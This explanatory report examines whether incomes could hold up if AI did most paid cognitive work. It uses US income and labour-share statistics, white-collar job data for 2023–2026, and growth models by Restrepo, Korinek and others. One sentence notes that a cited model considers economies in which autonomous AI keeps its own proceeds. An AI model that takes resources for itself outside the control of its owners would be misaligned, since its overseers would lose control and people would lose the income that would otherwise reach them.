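# Whether an economy can support most people once AI does most paid cognitive work

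## How people get their income, and what a sustainable economy would require

Cognitive labour is paid work whose product is thinking, such as analysis, writing, programming, design, advice and administration. Most adults in rich countries live on wages, which also support their children and other relatives, and many earn those wages through cognitive labour. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now do part of this work, and economists have begun to ask what would happen to living standards if it did nearly all of it more cheaply than people. AI able to do essentially all economically valuable cognitive work is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Some economists instead use the term "transformative AI", often meaning machines that also do the physical work.

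No country has yet had AI do most of its paid cognitive work. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, the US central banker Michael Barr (2026) saw little evidence in July of job displacement across the whole economy. This section considers what would follow if it did happen, starting with where people get their income now.

### Wages, property and transfers

A household can get money by working, owning assets that pay a return, or receiving transfers from the state or family. The US figures below come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal Income and Outlays, December 2025* (2026) and show that month's income at an annual rate.

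| Source of personal income | $ billion | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Employee pay and benefits | 15,967 | 60% |
| Income of business proprietors | 2,122 | 8% |
| Rent | 1,113 | 4% |
| Interest and dividends | 4,248 | 16% |
| Transfers, nearly all from government | 5,109 | 19% |
| Less social insurance contributions | −2,045 | −8% |
| Total | 26,512 | 100% (after rounding) |

Proprietors' income combines income from labour and capital, since a self-employed plumber's takings pay for both the plumber's time and the van. The total for transfers overstates what households can spend freely, because 46% of it is Medicare and Medicaid, public health insurance for mainly older people and for people on low incomes, which pays for treatment and cannot be spent on groceries. Unemployment insurance, which supports people who have just lost a job, makes up less than 1% of transfers. Support within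 families does not appear in the national total, because one household's gift is another's outlay and the two cancel, but it still matters because several people may depend on one parent's wage.

Labour income made up most of the average US household's income before means-tested benefits and taxes in every fifth of the income distribution, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *The Distribution of Household Income, 2022* (2026). Few households have much property to fall back on. The bottom half of US households hold less than 3% of wealth, according to Federal Reserve figures cited by Barr.

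Economists use "capital" to mean everything productive that people can own, including buildings, machines, chips, robots and company shares. If a bakery buys an oven for $10,000 and earns $800 a year from it after running costs and wear, the return on that capital is 8%. Compute, the hardware and running time that AI systems need, is one kind of capital. A firm that rents 100 AI chips for ten hours at $2 per chip-hour buys 1,000 chip-hours of compute for $2,000.

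The Gini coefficient measures inequality in income or wealth, from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). If a tenth of the population shared everything equally and the rest had nothing, it would be 0.9. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites US values of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares. So when national income shifts from pay to property, it goes to far fewer people, unless ownership changes as well.

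Economists track that shift with the labour share, the fraction of income from production that goes to workers. A firm that adds $100 of value and pays its staff $53 has a labour share of 53%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put the share at 52.8% of output in US nonfarm business in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The index in the Bureau's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) implies a little under 52.5% for the third quarter. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reports that the share stayed roughly between 60% and 65% from the Second World War until early this century.

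Labour's share of income varies with the measure used. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) puts employee compensation at 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, but that base covers all income from domestic production, including government and housing. The 60% in the table is higher because it is a share of personal income, which excludes profits that companies retain. None of these figures is good evidence about AI on its own. On the statistics bureau's index, the labour share was about 56% in 2017, before today's chatbots existed, so other causes must explain half or more of the fall.

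### Why earlier automation did not end paid work

Two inputs are substitutes if having more of one reduces the need for the other, and complements if having more of one makes the other more valuable. Suppose a law firm with ten lawyers buys software that drafts contracts. If the firm then needs only six lawyers, the software is a substitute for lawyers. If cheaper contracts bring in so many clients that the firm needs twelve, the software is a complement.

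Automation has usually eliminated some work and created other work. When a product takes less labour to make, its price falls and people tend to buy more of it. If a yard of cloth needs half the labour it used to, total hours of weaving fall by half if people buy the same amount as before, but rise by half if they buy three times as much. If demand grows less than that, buyers have money left for other things, which also take labour to produce. People are also needed to build, operate, repair and sell the new machinery. People kept finding work because some useful work always remained that machines could not do.

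In Britain during the industrial revolution, this took a long time. Mechanised spinning first made yarn so cheap that hand-loom weavers were in great demand. Power looms then replaced them, and their number fell from around 240,000 in the 1820s to under 50,000 by 1850. The cotton mills were hiring throughout, but many of the new workers were women and children rather than displaced weavers.

Output also rose well before pay did. In a 2009 article that named the period "Engels' pause", the economic historian Robert Allen calculated that output per worker grew by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages grew by 12%. Over the next sixty years, real wages grew by 123% and output per worker by 90%. Allen argues that wages lagged at first because the new techniques needed a great deal of capital. In his account, profits took a growing share of income, and owners had to reinvest them for decades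 before there was enough machinery per worker to raise wages.

The economist Anton Korinek (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, explains the same history by which input was scarce. Before the Industrial Revolution, land was scarce and labour was cheap. Industry could then add factories and machines much faster than the workforce grew, so labour became scarce and wages rose. Living standards in advanced economies have grown about twentyfold since. Barr also holds that new technology creates more jobs than it destroys in the long run, but warns that the harm to displaced workers can be large and persistent.

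Wages recovered because machines still needed people, and AI might not need them. Korinek has in mind systems that master every form of human cognitive work, "including new tasks that don't even exist yet". Products would still get cheaper and demand would still rise, as before. But firms would meet the extra demand by running more compute, and AI would also take on any new tasks. Firms could then reproduce labour as they do machinery, so it would lose the scarcity that made it valuable.

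The main dispute is over how complete that loss would be. In *Transformative AI*, a lecture at the Bank of England, Korinek (2026) lists work that might stay human. Some of it would do so only temporarily, while technology is still spreading, the law requires a person, or customers trust people more. Other roles may last: care and company that people want from another human, sport and art, religious practice, and the oversight of AI. These roles seem unlikely to absorb most of today's office workers, though a much richer society might choose to spend a large part of its income on such work.

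### Three scenarios

The dispute is about the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace one input with another when relative prices change. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines, and firms respond by using 15% more machines per worker, the elasticity is about 1.5. In the standard model with competitive markets, as capital per worker grows, capital's share of income rises if the elasticity is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. For example, if capital earns 40% of income and the amount of capital per worker doubles, an elasticity of 2 raises capital's share to about 49%. An elasticity of 0.5 lowers it to 25%, because workers are now scarcer relative to capital and hard to replace with it.

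Growiec and colleagues apply this to AI. Output in their model needs physical capital, which includes compute and robots, together with a cognitive input S that directs it, and the two are complements. People's cognitive work H and AI combine to make S:

S = (βH^ω + (1 − β)AI^ω)^(1/ω)

Here β is the weight of human work, and the elasticity of substitution between people and AI is 1/(1 − ω). The equation describes different economies depending on the value of ω.

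In the first scenario AI remains a tool. The value of ω is negative, the elasticity is below 1, and more AI makes human thinking more valuable. The supply of human thinking limits what AI can add, however fast AI grows. AI's share of income rises for a while and then shrinks towards zero, and labour keeps a stable share.

In the second scenario, AI does some essential cognitive tasks alone, while others still need a person. Workers move into the remaining tasks, where they are scarce and well paid. Output grows much more than in the tool scenario, and the owners of AI may take a large share of it for a long time. Eventually, the tasks that only people can do make up most of the costs, for the same reason that haircuts become more expensive relative to factory goods (Baumol's cost disease). Income then ends up divided as it is in the tool scenario.

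In the third, AI automates nearly all cognitive work. ω is positive, the elasticity is above 1, and production can continue without people's thinking. Labour's share tends to zero, and so does the share of AI software, because software can spread to whatever hardware exists. Hardware and other physical capital are then the scarce inputs, and their owners' share tends to 100%. A tiny share of a much larger total could still be a decent wage, so the shares alone do not determine what people would earn.

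These results depend on an assumed value of ω, which nobody can yet measure for AI that does not exist. They give the shares an economy would eventually approach, but not how long that would take, and Engels' pause shows that it can take longer than a working life. Each scenario also assumes that people still own the AI and collect what it earns, though Growiec and colleagues also consider economies in which autonomous AI keeps the proceeds.

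People may keep doing physical work for longer than cognitive work. The full-automation case in the model includes robots, but Growiec and colleagues note in a footnote that manual workers may take longer to replace, and that a shortage of robots could favour them for a time. In Korinek's account, cognitive labour loses value first and physical labour "soon" after, once robots can build robots. In the meantime, a roofer's pay might hold steady or even rise, although former office workers would be competing for the same jobs.

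### Four tests of sustainability

An economy in the third scenario, or well into the second, would probably produce far more than today's. To support most people over decades, it would have to meet four conditions, and it could meet some but not others.

In a sustainable economy, most people would have an adequate income, whatever its source. Average income doesn't show whether they do. If nine people earn $50,000 and the tenth earns $150,000, the average is $60,000. If the nine then earn $20,000 and the tenth earns $1 million, the average nearly doubles, although most of the group is poorer. Prices matter as much as incomes. Korinek expects computers and robots to become cheaper relative to other things, while energy, food and housing may become more expensive. A family that gets free expert advice on every subject but can't pay its rent doesn't have an adequate income.

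Someone must also buy the output, and many of today's buyers are workers. A household's marginal propensity to consume is the share of an extra dollar that it spends. A household that receives an extra $100 and spends $80 has a propensity of 0.8. If $1,000 of income moves from that household to a rich one with a propensity of 0.3, consumer spending falls by $500. Investment, government purchases or exports must then rise to make up the difference, or goods go unsold. Even selling all the output would not guarantee that most people had enough, because firms could sell everything they make to one another and to a wealthy minority.

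If wages no longer provide an adequate income, transfers will have to, but much of the money for transfers now comes from wages. Social insurance contributions, which American workers and their employers pay mostly as a percentage of earnings, equal about 40% of all the transfers in the table above. A government that lost this revenue just as more people needed help would have to tax property income instead, but Growiec and colleagues point out that capital moves abroad far more easily than workers do.

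The fourth condition is political durability. Those in power must keep the arrangement going, even after most people have lost the leverage that comes from being needed at work. A later legislature can cut what an earlier one granted. Korinek warns of a vicious circle in which inequality erodes democracy and weaker democracy lets inequality grow. This is a conjecture that the equations above cannot test. In the model, a tax on capital reduces inequality because the government levies it and pays out the proceeds. Whether a real government would keep doing so for decades, once its revenue no longer came from its citizens' work, depends on its institutions.

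## White-collar jobs in the United States, 2023 to 2026

By December 2026, AI had not replaced most paid cognitive work in the United States. Unemployment was 4.0%, and employers were laying off few people. But the industries that do much of the country's office work had been slowly losing jobs since 2023, while the rest of the economy added them. Economists disagree about how much of this decline is due to AI.

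### The missing jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies job-market data, and RAISE US, a non-profit that helps workers adapt to AI, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. The report estimates white-collar employment at about 31.9 million. If it had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019, it would have reached 33.4 million, so 1.5 million jobs are "missing". Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, add that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy gained 4.4 million jobs. RAISE US has support from companies with a stake in AI, and its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, according to Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*.

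To build a trend line like this, researchers find the growth rate that best fits employment over some period before the pandemic and extend it to the present. They then subtract the actual number of jobs from the projected number to get the number of missing jobs. At least 800,000 of the 1.5 million missing jobs were never created, so they are not job losses.

The result depends heavily on the period chosen. *Three Million Missing Jobs*, by Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, found a gap twice as large using data to February 2026. Levanon fitted the trend line to 2015–19 only, when employment in finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services grew by 1.9% a year, and found employment in these industries about 8% below the line. If the true trend had been 1.4% a year, the same employment figures would give a gap more than a third smaller. The two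 estimates also cover somewhat different jobs, since Levanon's figures imply actual employment of around 34.5 million.

A trend line drawn through the late 2010s can overstate a later shortfall in jobs. Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin, in *Missing Workers and Missing Jobs Since the Pandemic* (2023), examined an earlier claim that the whole US economy was more than five million jobs short. They found that number inflated because the trend was based on the assumption that unemployment would keep falling as it had before the pandemic. Unemployment fell from 5.7% at the start of 2015 to about 3.6% at the end of 2019, and employers could not have kept hiring from the unemployed at that rate for another six years. This objection applies less to the November report, which uses a longer period that includes the recession of 2008–09.

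A rougher check compares white-collar jobs with other jobs instead of with their pre-pandemic trend. The United States has about 159 million jobs, according to Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026), so the 4.4 million added outside white-collar work since April 2023 amount to growth of about 3.6%. If white-collar employment had grown as fast, it would be about 1.9 million higher than it is. This check exaggerates the problem somewhat because it starts when white-collar employment was near its peak. Still, by either measure, office employers have clearly acted differently from other employers.

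These counts are only a proxy for cognitive labour. Levanon counts everyone who works in certain industries, whatever their job, and the November report appears to do much the same. His total includes office cleaners and security guards who work for contractors, but leaves out accountants who work for hospitals.

### Other explanations for the gap

The report's researchers acknowledge that AI may not explain all the missing jobs, and also mention higher interest rates and the reversal of heavy hiring during the pandemic. Borrowing was very cheap in 2020 and 2021, and many firms hired more people than they turned out to need. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, then raised its main interest rate from near zero in March 2022 to more than 5% by the middle of 2023. Overstaffed firms can cut back for years by leaving vacant jobs unfilled.

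The timing supports this explanation, at least for the early part of the decline. Employment in the core white-collar industries peaked in November 2022, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026). OpenAI released ChatGPT on the last day of that month, so it could not have started the decline.

Levanon argues that temporary causes should have faded by now, but the gap between employment and its trend is still widening. He also notes that information, the sector closest to "tech", accounts for less than a tenth of his missing jobs, and that finance, information and professional services are each about 8% below trend. This makes it less likely that the gap is simply the result of technology firms hiring too many programmers, although the official statistics place many software firms under professional services. The widening gap is weaker evidence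 than it looks, because if growth slows permanently for any reason, employment falls further below a fixed trend line every year. Slower growth in the number of available workers would have this effect, as would moving office work abroad.

Output in these industries kept growing while employment fell. This is evidence against a slump in demand for their services, which would have reduced both. It is consistent with AI making each worker more productive, but also with firms cutting staff they had never needed.

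AI can also reduce employment before it does anyone's job. Axios lists some cost-cutting in anticipation of AI productivity gains among the likely causes. A manager who expects software to take over part of a team's work next year may decide not to replace an analyst who leaves this year. If the software can't do that work, the firm will have to hire again. In employment figures alone, the analyst's unfilled job looks the same as one that software already does.

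AI has probably contributed to the gap, and more in 2025 and 2026 than in 2023, because models became much more capable and more firms used them. Nobody has yet worked out how much of the 1.5 million is due to AI.

### Young workers

If firms adjust by hiring less, people looking for a first job should be affected first. *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* found that in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average. That share hardly changed across the broader economy. If 40 in every 100 postings were normally entry-level, a decline of that size would leave 37 to 39. The decline is small, but it is in the industries where one would expect it.

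The best-known evidence of a larger effect is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University published in August 2025. They used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for many US employers, to follow employment by age in occupations ranked by how much of the work AI could do. After late 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% in the occupations where AI could do the most, relative to those where it could do the least. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall.

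The comparison controlled for changes that affected a whole firm, which removes much of the effect of interest rates. If high interest rates make a company cut all its junior staff equally, the jobs exposed to AI shrink along with the unexposed ones, and the measured effect of AI is zero. But the method can't rule out that companies short of money cut junior programmers before junior salespeople for reasons unrelated to AI.

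Robert Fairlie and Jane Wu at the University of California, Los Angeles, looked for the effect in unemployment instead. Their 2026 paper, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. They studied people aged 22 to 25 who had left education with a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification. They concentrated on June, July and August, when new graduates look for work and the group's unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. They expected 2026 to be the first summer in which firms used AI widely enough for its effect on graduates to show.

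Fairlie and Wu compared that summer with the previous four years, and recent graduates with both older graduates and young people without a degree. They subtracted one group's change from another's. For example, if unemployment rises from 7% to 9% among recent graduates and from 2% to 3% among older ones, something affecting all graduates could account for one point of the recent graduates' rise. The other point needs an explanation specific to the young.

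Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise of either kind. The official rate leaves out people who want a job but have not searched in the past four weeks, so they also counted these "sidelined" graduates. Including them added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but it still did not rise significantly in 2026. They found some evidence of higher unemployment in occupations that people can do remotely. Those are mostly jobs done on a screen, which AI might do but firms might also move abroad.

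This result weakens the claim that AI has shut graduates out of work. It doesn't exclude a modest effect, because a survey of the whole population reaches only a limited number of recent graduates and could miss a small rise in their unemployment. The unemployment rate can also miss damage to careers. A graduate who wanted to be a research analyst and now waits tables counts as employed, and one who returns to university because there are no jobs is no longer in the group being measured.

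The Stanford and Los Angeles findings can both be true, because young people may be finding fewer jobs in exposed occupations and taking other work. Fairlie and Wu list a 2026 version of the Stanford study among several that report sizeable declines, and they list about as many in which researchers find limited effects or prefer other explanations.

### Slow hiring and few layoffs

Employers hired workers equal to 3.4% of employment in October 2026, according to *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026). That month, about twice as many workers quit (2.1%) as were laid off or dismissed (1%).

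A firm can therefore shrink quickly without dismissing anyone. If 2.1% of its staff quit every month and it hires no replacements, it will be 22% smaller after a year. Quit rates vary between industries, and bank staff may well stay longer than restaurant staff, but low layoffs alone do not show that jobs are safe. Shrinking this way hurts people outside the firm who would have filled the empty posts. Workers inside it may also feel stuck. The quits rate fell slightly in October, which usually means people are less confident of finding a better job. Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three US presidents, wants governments to aim for full employment partly because a tight job market gives workers the option of moving to a better job.

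November's figures fit this pattern. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that payrolls fell by 6,000, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. Heather Long, chief economist at Navy Federal Credit Union, called the report "shockingly weak", but Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called it "awesomely strong", saying that nearly everyone who wants a job has one.

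They can disagree so sharply because the supply of workers is shrinking too. The labour force, meaning everyone working or looking for work, lost a million people over the year. American Action Forum's *The Mystery of the Missing Workers* attributes its weak growth to low fertility, reduced immigration and deportations, and notes that the economy then needs almost no new jobs to keep unemployment down. *Delayed Jobs Report Shows Softening Labor Market, Rise in Unemployment* (Maurer, 2025) puts the official unemployment rate at 4.6% in November 2025. A drop from 4.6% to 4.0% means roughly a million fewer unemployed people. The labour force shrank by about the same number, so the household survey implies that employment barely rose over the year. Employers' records show slightly more growth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 885,000 more payroll jobs in October than a year earlier, a rise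 of about 0.6%, but later revised the autumn figures down.

Low unemployment is weaker evidence against displacement than it would be in a growing labour force. Some of the people who left the labour force may have given up looking for office work, although retirement and emigration would produce the same figures.

Job openings are more direct evidence of what employers want. They rose by 214,000 in October, and Irwin reports increases of 162,000 in finance and insurance and 108,000 in professional and business services. These fields are among the most exposed to AI, and without them total openings would have fallen. Firms that had found a cheap replacement for their office staff would be unlikely to advertise for more. But these figures cover only one month, and the hiring rate did not rise with openings.

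### Productivity and the labour share

If AI were doing a large part of the country's office work, output per hour should be rising fast. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. That growth rate is at the low end of the range for the past two years and close to the average since the Second World War. The core white-collar industries employ about a fifth of American workers. If AI took over half the work in those industries, output stayed the same and the displaced workers found no other work, hours worked across the economy would fall by roughly a tenth and output per hour would rise by about 11%.

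The labour share has moved more. With employee compensation at 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, 2026 is on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929, as International Business Times reports. This is what the models of full automation predict, but the share can fall for much more ordinary reasons. It equals real hourly pay divided by output per hour:

labour share = (hourly pay × hours) / (price × output) = (hourly pay / price) / (output / hours)

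The labour share falls whenever real pay grows more slowly than productivity. Rainey reports that hourly wages rose by 3% in the year to November while prices rose by 3.7%, so real pay fell by about 0.7%. With productivity growing at 2.1%, a labour share of 53% would drop to about 51.6% in one year. This calculation is rough because consumer prices differ from the prices businesses charge and wages leave out benefits. Still, when prices rise faster than pay, the labour share can fall even if no machine replaces a worker.

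AI can also lower labour's share of national income without displacing anybody. When a chipmaker doubles its profits by selling to data centres and keeps the same staff, a larger share of national income goes to its shareholders and a smaller share to workers. Economists have blamed the decline before today's AI on weaker unions, competition from imports and the growth of a few very profitable companies, and those causes remain.

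### Signs that mass replacement had begun

No agreed threshold separates slow hiring from mass replacement. The table compares the figures from late 2026 with changes that would be hard to explain without mass replacement, especially if several happened at once.

| Measure | Latest figure | Sign of mass replacement |
|---|---|---|
| White-collar employment | Down about 2% since April 2023 | Falls of several percent a year while output grows |
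| Layoffs | 1% of all jobs a month | A lasting rise in office industries without a recession |
| Openings in finance and professional services | Up by 270,000 in October | A steep decline that lasts for many months |
| Graduate unemployment | No significant rise among recent graduates in summer 2026 | A rise relative to other workers that spreads to experienced graduates |
| Output per hour | Up 2.1% in a year | Growth far above the usual 2% or so |

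Output helps distinguish job losses caused by AI from those caused by a recession. In a recession, firms sell less and need fewer people, so output and employment fall together. If AI replaced office workers on a large scale, banks and law firms would produce as much as before, or more, with far fewer staff.

Pay data would help distinguish a fall in demand for workers from a fall in supply. If retirement and lower immigration made accountants scarce, firms would employ fewer of them but pay them more. If AI took over accounting work, accountants' employment and pay would both fall relative to those of, say, electricians. The general slowdown in wage growth in 2026 doesn't show which has happened, because it isn't specific to office work.

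Researchers can also measure how fast the mix of occupations is changing. If large numbers of displaced office workers were moving into manual and care work, this measure would rise even if unemployment did not. In October 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale University calculated what share of workers would have had to change occupation to restore the mix that existed when ChatGPT was released. It found that the mix was changing only slightly faster than during the early spread of the internet, and that the change had begun before ChatGPT's release. Firms used AI much less at the time of the study than they do now, so the result is more useful as a baseline than as evidence about 2026.

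## What human work would earn: Restrepo's model of an economy with AGI

If AI could do every job, people could still work, and some employers would still pay them. Labour data from 2026 can't show how much they would pay, because AI has not yet taken over most cognitive work, so economists use models. One of the clearest is by Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale University who sits on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that AGI can do all economically valuable work, including physical work done through machines. In this model, people still earn something, but no more than the cost of the compute that could do the same work, and their share of total income shrinks towards zero.

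### Bottleneck and supplementary work

The amount X of any kind of work that gets done is

X = L + Q/α

Here L is hours of human work, Q is the compute assigned to the same work, and α is the compute needed to match one hour of human work. If an accountant needs an hour for a tax return and an AI system needs three chip-hours, α is 3, and 30 chip-hours add as much as ten hours of accountants' time. Until a machine can do the work, α is infinite and the second term is zero. Restrepo defines AGI as technology that makes α finite for every kind of work, and assumes that total compute then grows without limit.

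All these kinds of work combine to produce the economy's output. A kind of work is a bottleneck if, for output to keep growing, either people or machines must do ever more of it or its value must rise without limit. Restrepo's examples include food and energy production, infrastructure maintenance, science and national security. Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing without more of it and without its price soaring. Restrepo suggests arts and crafts, hospitality, design, customer support and perhaps academic economics. These lists are guesses, since the boundary depends on what people in a much richer society would want.

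AI eventually takes on all the bottleneck work. Suppose, for example, that only people grew food and AI did everything else. As compute grew, the economy would produce more of everything except food. Food would become so valuable compared with other goods that moving some compute into farming would be profitable, however large α was for farm work. People might keep farming alongside the machines, but growth would no longer depend on them.

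The price of supplementary work need not rise that far, so firms may never find it worth using compute to automate it. Restrepo says much of today's work may survive for this reason. Fortune (2026) reported this more firmly, as an argument that most human work won't be automated. Even if that is right, wages don't grow in jobs that survive because they aren't worth automating.

### The ceiling on pay

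The ceiling follows from the equation for X. Rearranging it gives X = (Q + αL)/α, so an hour of human work adds exactly as much as α units of compute. Once AI is doing every kind of work, the economy behaves as if it had a single pool of compute, to which people contribute their equivalent. Restrepo also assumes constant returns to scale, which means that doubling every input doubles output. Output Y is then proportional to the size of the pool:

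Y = A × (total compute + compute equivalent of all human work)

A is the extra output from one more unit of compute. In a competitive market each input earns what it adds, so a unit of compute earns A and an hour of human work earns

wage = A × α

Workers do best in whichever job, among those they can do, has the highest α, because that is where they save the most compute.

Suppose compute rents for $2 per chip-hour and one chip can do an hour of a paralegal's work in an hour. No employer will then pay a paralegal more than $2 an hour. If it took 20 chips to do that hour's work, the ceiling would be $40 an hour. People in supplementary jobs that AI doesn't do earn less than the ceiling for their work, because otherwise employers would rent the chips instead.

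The ceiling on a paralegal's pay depends on what else the chips could do. Suppose chips are scarce and drug companies can earn $50 from each chip-hour spent designing medicines. They will bid the rent up to nearly $50, and law firms will have to match it. A paralegal can then ask for almost $50 an hour, even though neither the paralegal nor the AI has become better at legal work. If chipmakers later build so many chips that the least valuable project still running brings in only $1 per chip-hour, the ceiling drops to $1, because the value of that project determines the rent.

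In the long run of Restrepo's model, A settles at a constant. Wages then stop growing, while output grows as fast as compute. Labour's share of income is the compute equivalent of human work divided by the sum of that equivalent and the compute itself. If human work is equivalent to 100 units of compute and there are 100 units of actual compute, labour's share is half. When actual compute reaches 9,900 units, labour's share is 1%, although wages are the same.

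The share might not take centuries to fall that far. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 computations a second. If AI software were as efficient as the brain, they write, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, and that capacity has been doubling roughly every ten months. At that pace, the chips would match 8 billion brains in about eight years. If the brain performs 10^18 computations a second, the top of the range Restrepo uses, matching them would take about eight years more.

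Growth in compute may not continue at that pace. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a commentary on Restrepo's paper, point out that the yearly improvement in microprocessors' performance per dollar fell from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–13. They also cite computer vision research that found people would remain cheaper than machines at some tasks for decades, even if the cost of automating those tasks halved every year. The model's ceiling on wages would not affect anyone's pay while it remained far above today's wage.

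Wages could also start growing again if AI did scientific research. Restrepo extends the model with a level of technology, Z, which multiplies output and improves as more compute goes into science. The wage becomes Z × A × α, so it rises with technology. Suppose compute grows by 30% a year and new ideas get harder to find at the rate implied by an estimate that Trammell and Korinek cite. Technology and wages would then grow by about 10% a year and output by about 40%, so labour's share would still tend to zero.

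### Average pay before and after AGI

Restrepo concludes that average wages would be at least as high after AGI as before it. That can hold even if a paralegal earns $2 an hour, because prices would fall as well. Suppose an hour of any work costs at most $2, and a chair takes an hour of work and no other inputs. The chair then costs about $2, so an hour's pay would still buy what an hour of work produces.

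The proof relies on a hypothetical community without AI. If AGI cut the pay of 100 workers from $50,000 to $40,000 each, with prices unchanged, they could move away together and work as they used to, producing $50,000 each. The rest of the economy would lose only $40,000 of output for each worker who left, so total output would rise. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so the move can't raise output. This means the workers' average pay can't have fallen below $50,000.

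This argument fails if the community needs something that AI firms also want. If demand from data centres and robot factories adds $15,000 per worker to the rent on the community's land, each worker has $35,000 left, less than the $40,000 they would have had by staying where they were. Restrepo acknowledges that the result depends on compute and human skill being the only scarce inputs. He replies that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that the total of wages and land rents would rise in any case. But tenants pay land rent and don't receive it, so they could still be worse off even if that total rose.

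The proof also compares the AGI economy with a pre-AGI economy that has no compute at all, whereas today's workers already use computers and earn more because of them. Thompson and colleagues therefore say it is unclear whether workers would gain from moving from today's partial automation to full automation. They cite historical evidence that wages fall when machines take over the most expert parts of a job. They also question whether workers would still earn what they add to output if the owners of AI gained overwhelming political power.

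Finally, the result is about average pay, which can rise even if most workers earn less.

### Wages on the way to AGI

In Restrepo's model, how wages reach the ceiling depends on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, firms automate a task only when they have enough compute to spare. People then move gradually into other tasks, and the wages for each skill change smoothly, with some periods of decline. If compute is plentiful and AI's abilities are the limit, firms automate a task as soon as AI can do it, and wages can rise or fall suddenly. In this second case, automating the last task that a group of workers can do always cuts their pay, because they were earning extra for being the only ones who could do it.

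Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, show that wages can collapse before AI can do everything. They rank tasks by how much compute each requires and assume that automation moves up the ranking. Each advance raises productivity, because plentiful machines take over work that scarce people used to do. It also crowds workers into the remaining tasks, which lowers the value of each extra worker there. The productivity effect dominates at first, but the crowding effect dominates later.

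In one illustration, the economy has ten units of capital for each unit of labour, and tasks depend heavily on one another. Wages climb until machines can do a little over 80% of tasks, with no earlier decline to warn of the fall that follows. They then drop by about 85%, and by the time machines can do 91% of tasks, a unit of labour earns no more than a unit of capital.

Saving and investment work against the decline, because building more machines gives each remaining human task more capital to complement it, which raises wages. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation, and simulate it in four scenarios.

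| Scenario | Speed of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise steadily with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | A large share of tasks quickly, the rest slowly | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

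Of these scenarios, the bout of automation is the closest to an economy in which AI takes over most office work but much else still needs people. Wages recover in that scenario because investment eventually catches up and makes workers scarce again. The wait is nine years, which is too long for a family with a mortgage, though a young worker might live to benefit.

In the simulations' baseline AGI scenario, a government that began to slow automation in year 14 could prevent the collapse and keep wages growing indefinitely. The loss of output would be small at first, but eventually the country would forgo almost everything it could have produced.

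How far wages fall in these simulations is much less reliable than the shape of their path. In the blog post *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, the economist Philip Trammell objects that the model can produce almost any result. Korinek and Suh choose numbers that fit today's economy, then make people and machines perfect substitutes while holding one of those numbers fixed. They could just as well have held a different one fixed, and the final wage might then have been high. Trammell adds that Korinek agreed, in discussion, that there was no particular reason for the original choice. Trammell and Korinek therefore treat the early rise in wages as robust and the later fall as a possibility.

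### Why the models disagree

The results differ largely because of different assumptions about how output responds when the numbers of people and machines both grow. Trammell and Korinek compare a humanoid robot to an immigrant. Under constant returns, if immigrants have the same skills as locals and investors provide tools and buildings for the larger population, wages end up where they started. If the immigrants' skills differ, locals as a group gain from trading with them, although those who compete with them directly may lose. But if more workers must share a fixed amount of land, each produces less.

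Trammell's post sets out the combinations for an economy in which machines have become plentiful and workers are all alike.

| If labour and capital both double, output | Machines replace people perfectly | Machines are close but imperfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| More than doubles | Wages rise | Wages rise |
| Doubles | Wages could go either way | Wages rise |
| Less than doubles | Wages fall | Wages could go either way |

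Wages rise in most of the right-hand column because even slight complementarity with machines matters when there are enough of them. A musician who is slightly better with an AI accompanist gains something each time the accompanist improves.

Wages can fall even under constant returns if investment moves away from the tools that people use. A builder earns more with a digger than with a shovel. If fully robotic construction becomes much more profitable, investors will put their money into robots, and builders will have fewer diggers. Trammell and Korinek find that wages then rise only if the technology that helps human workers improves fast enough to make up for the loss. We can't tell from economic theory whether it will, because that depends on what engineers choose to develop and what they find.

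### Comparative advantage and the cost of living

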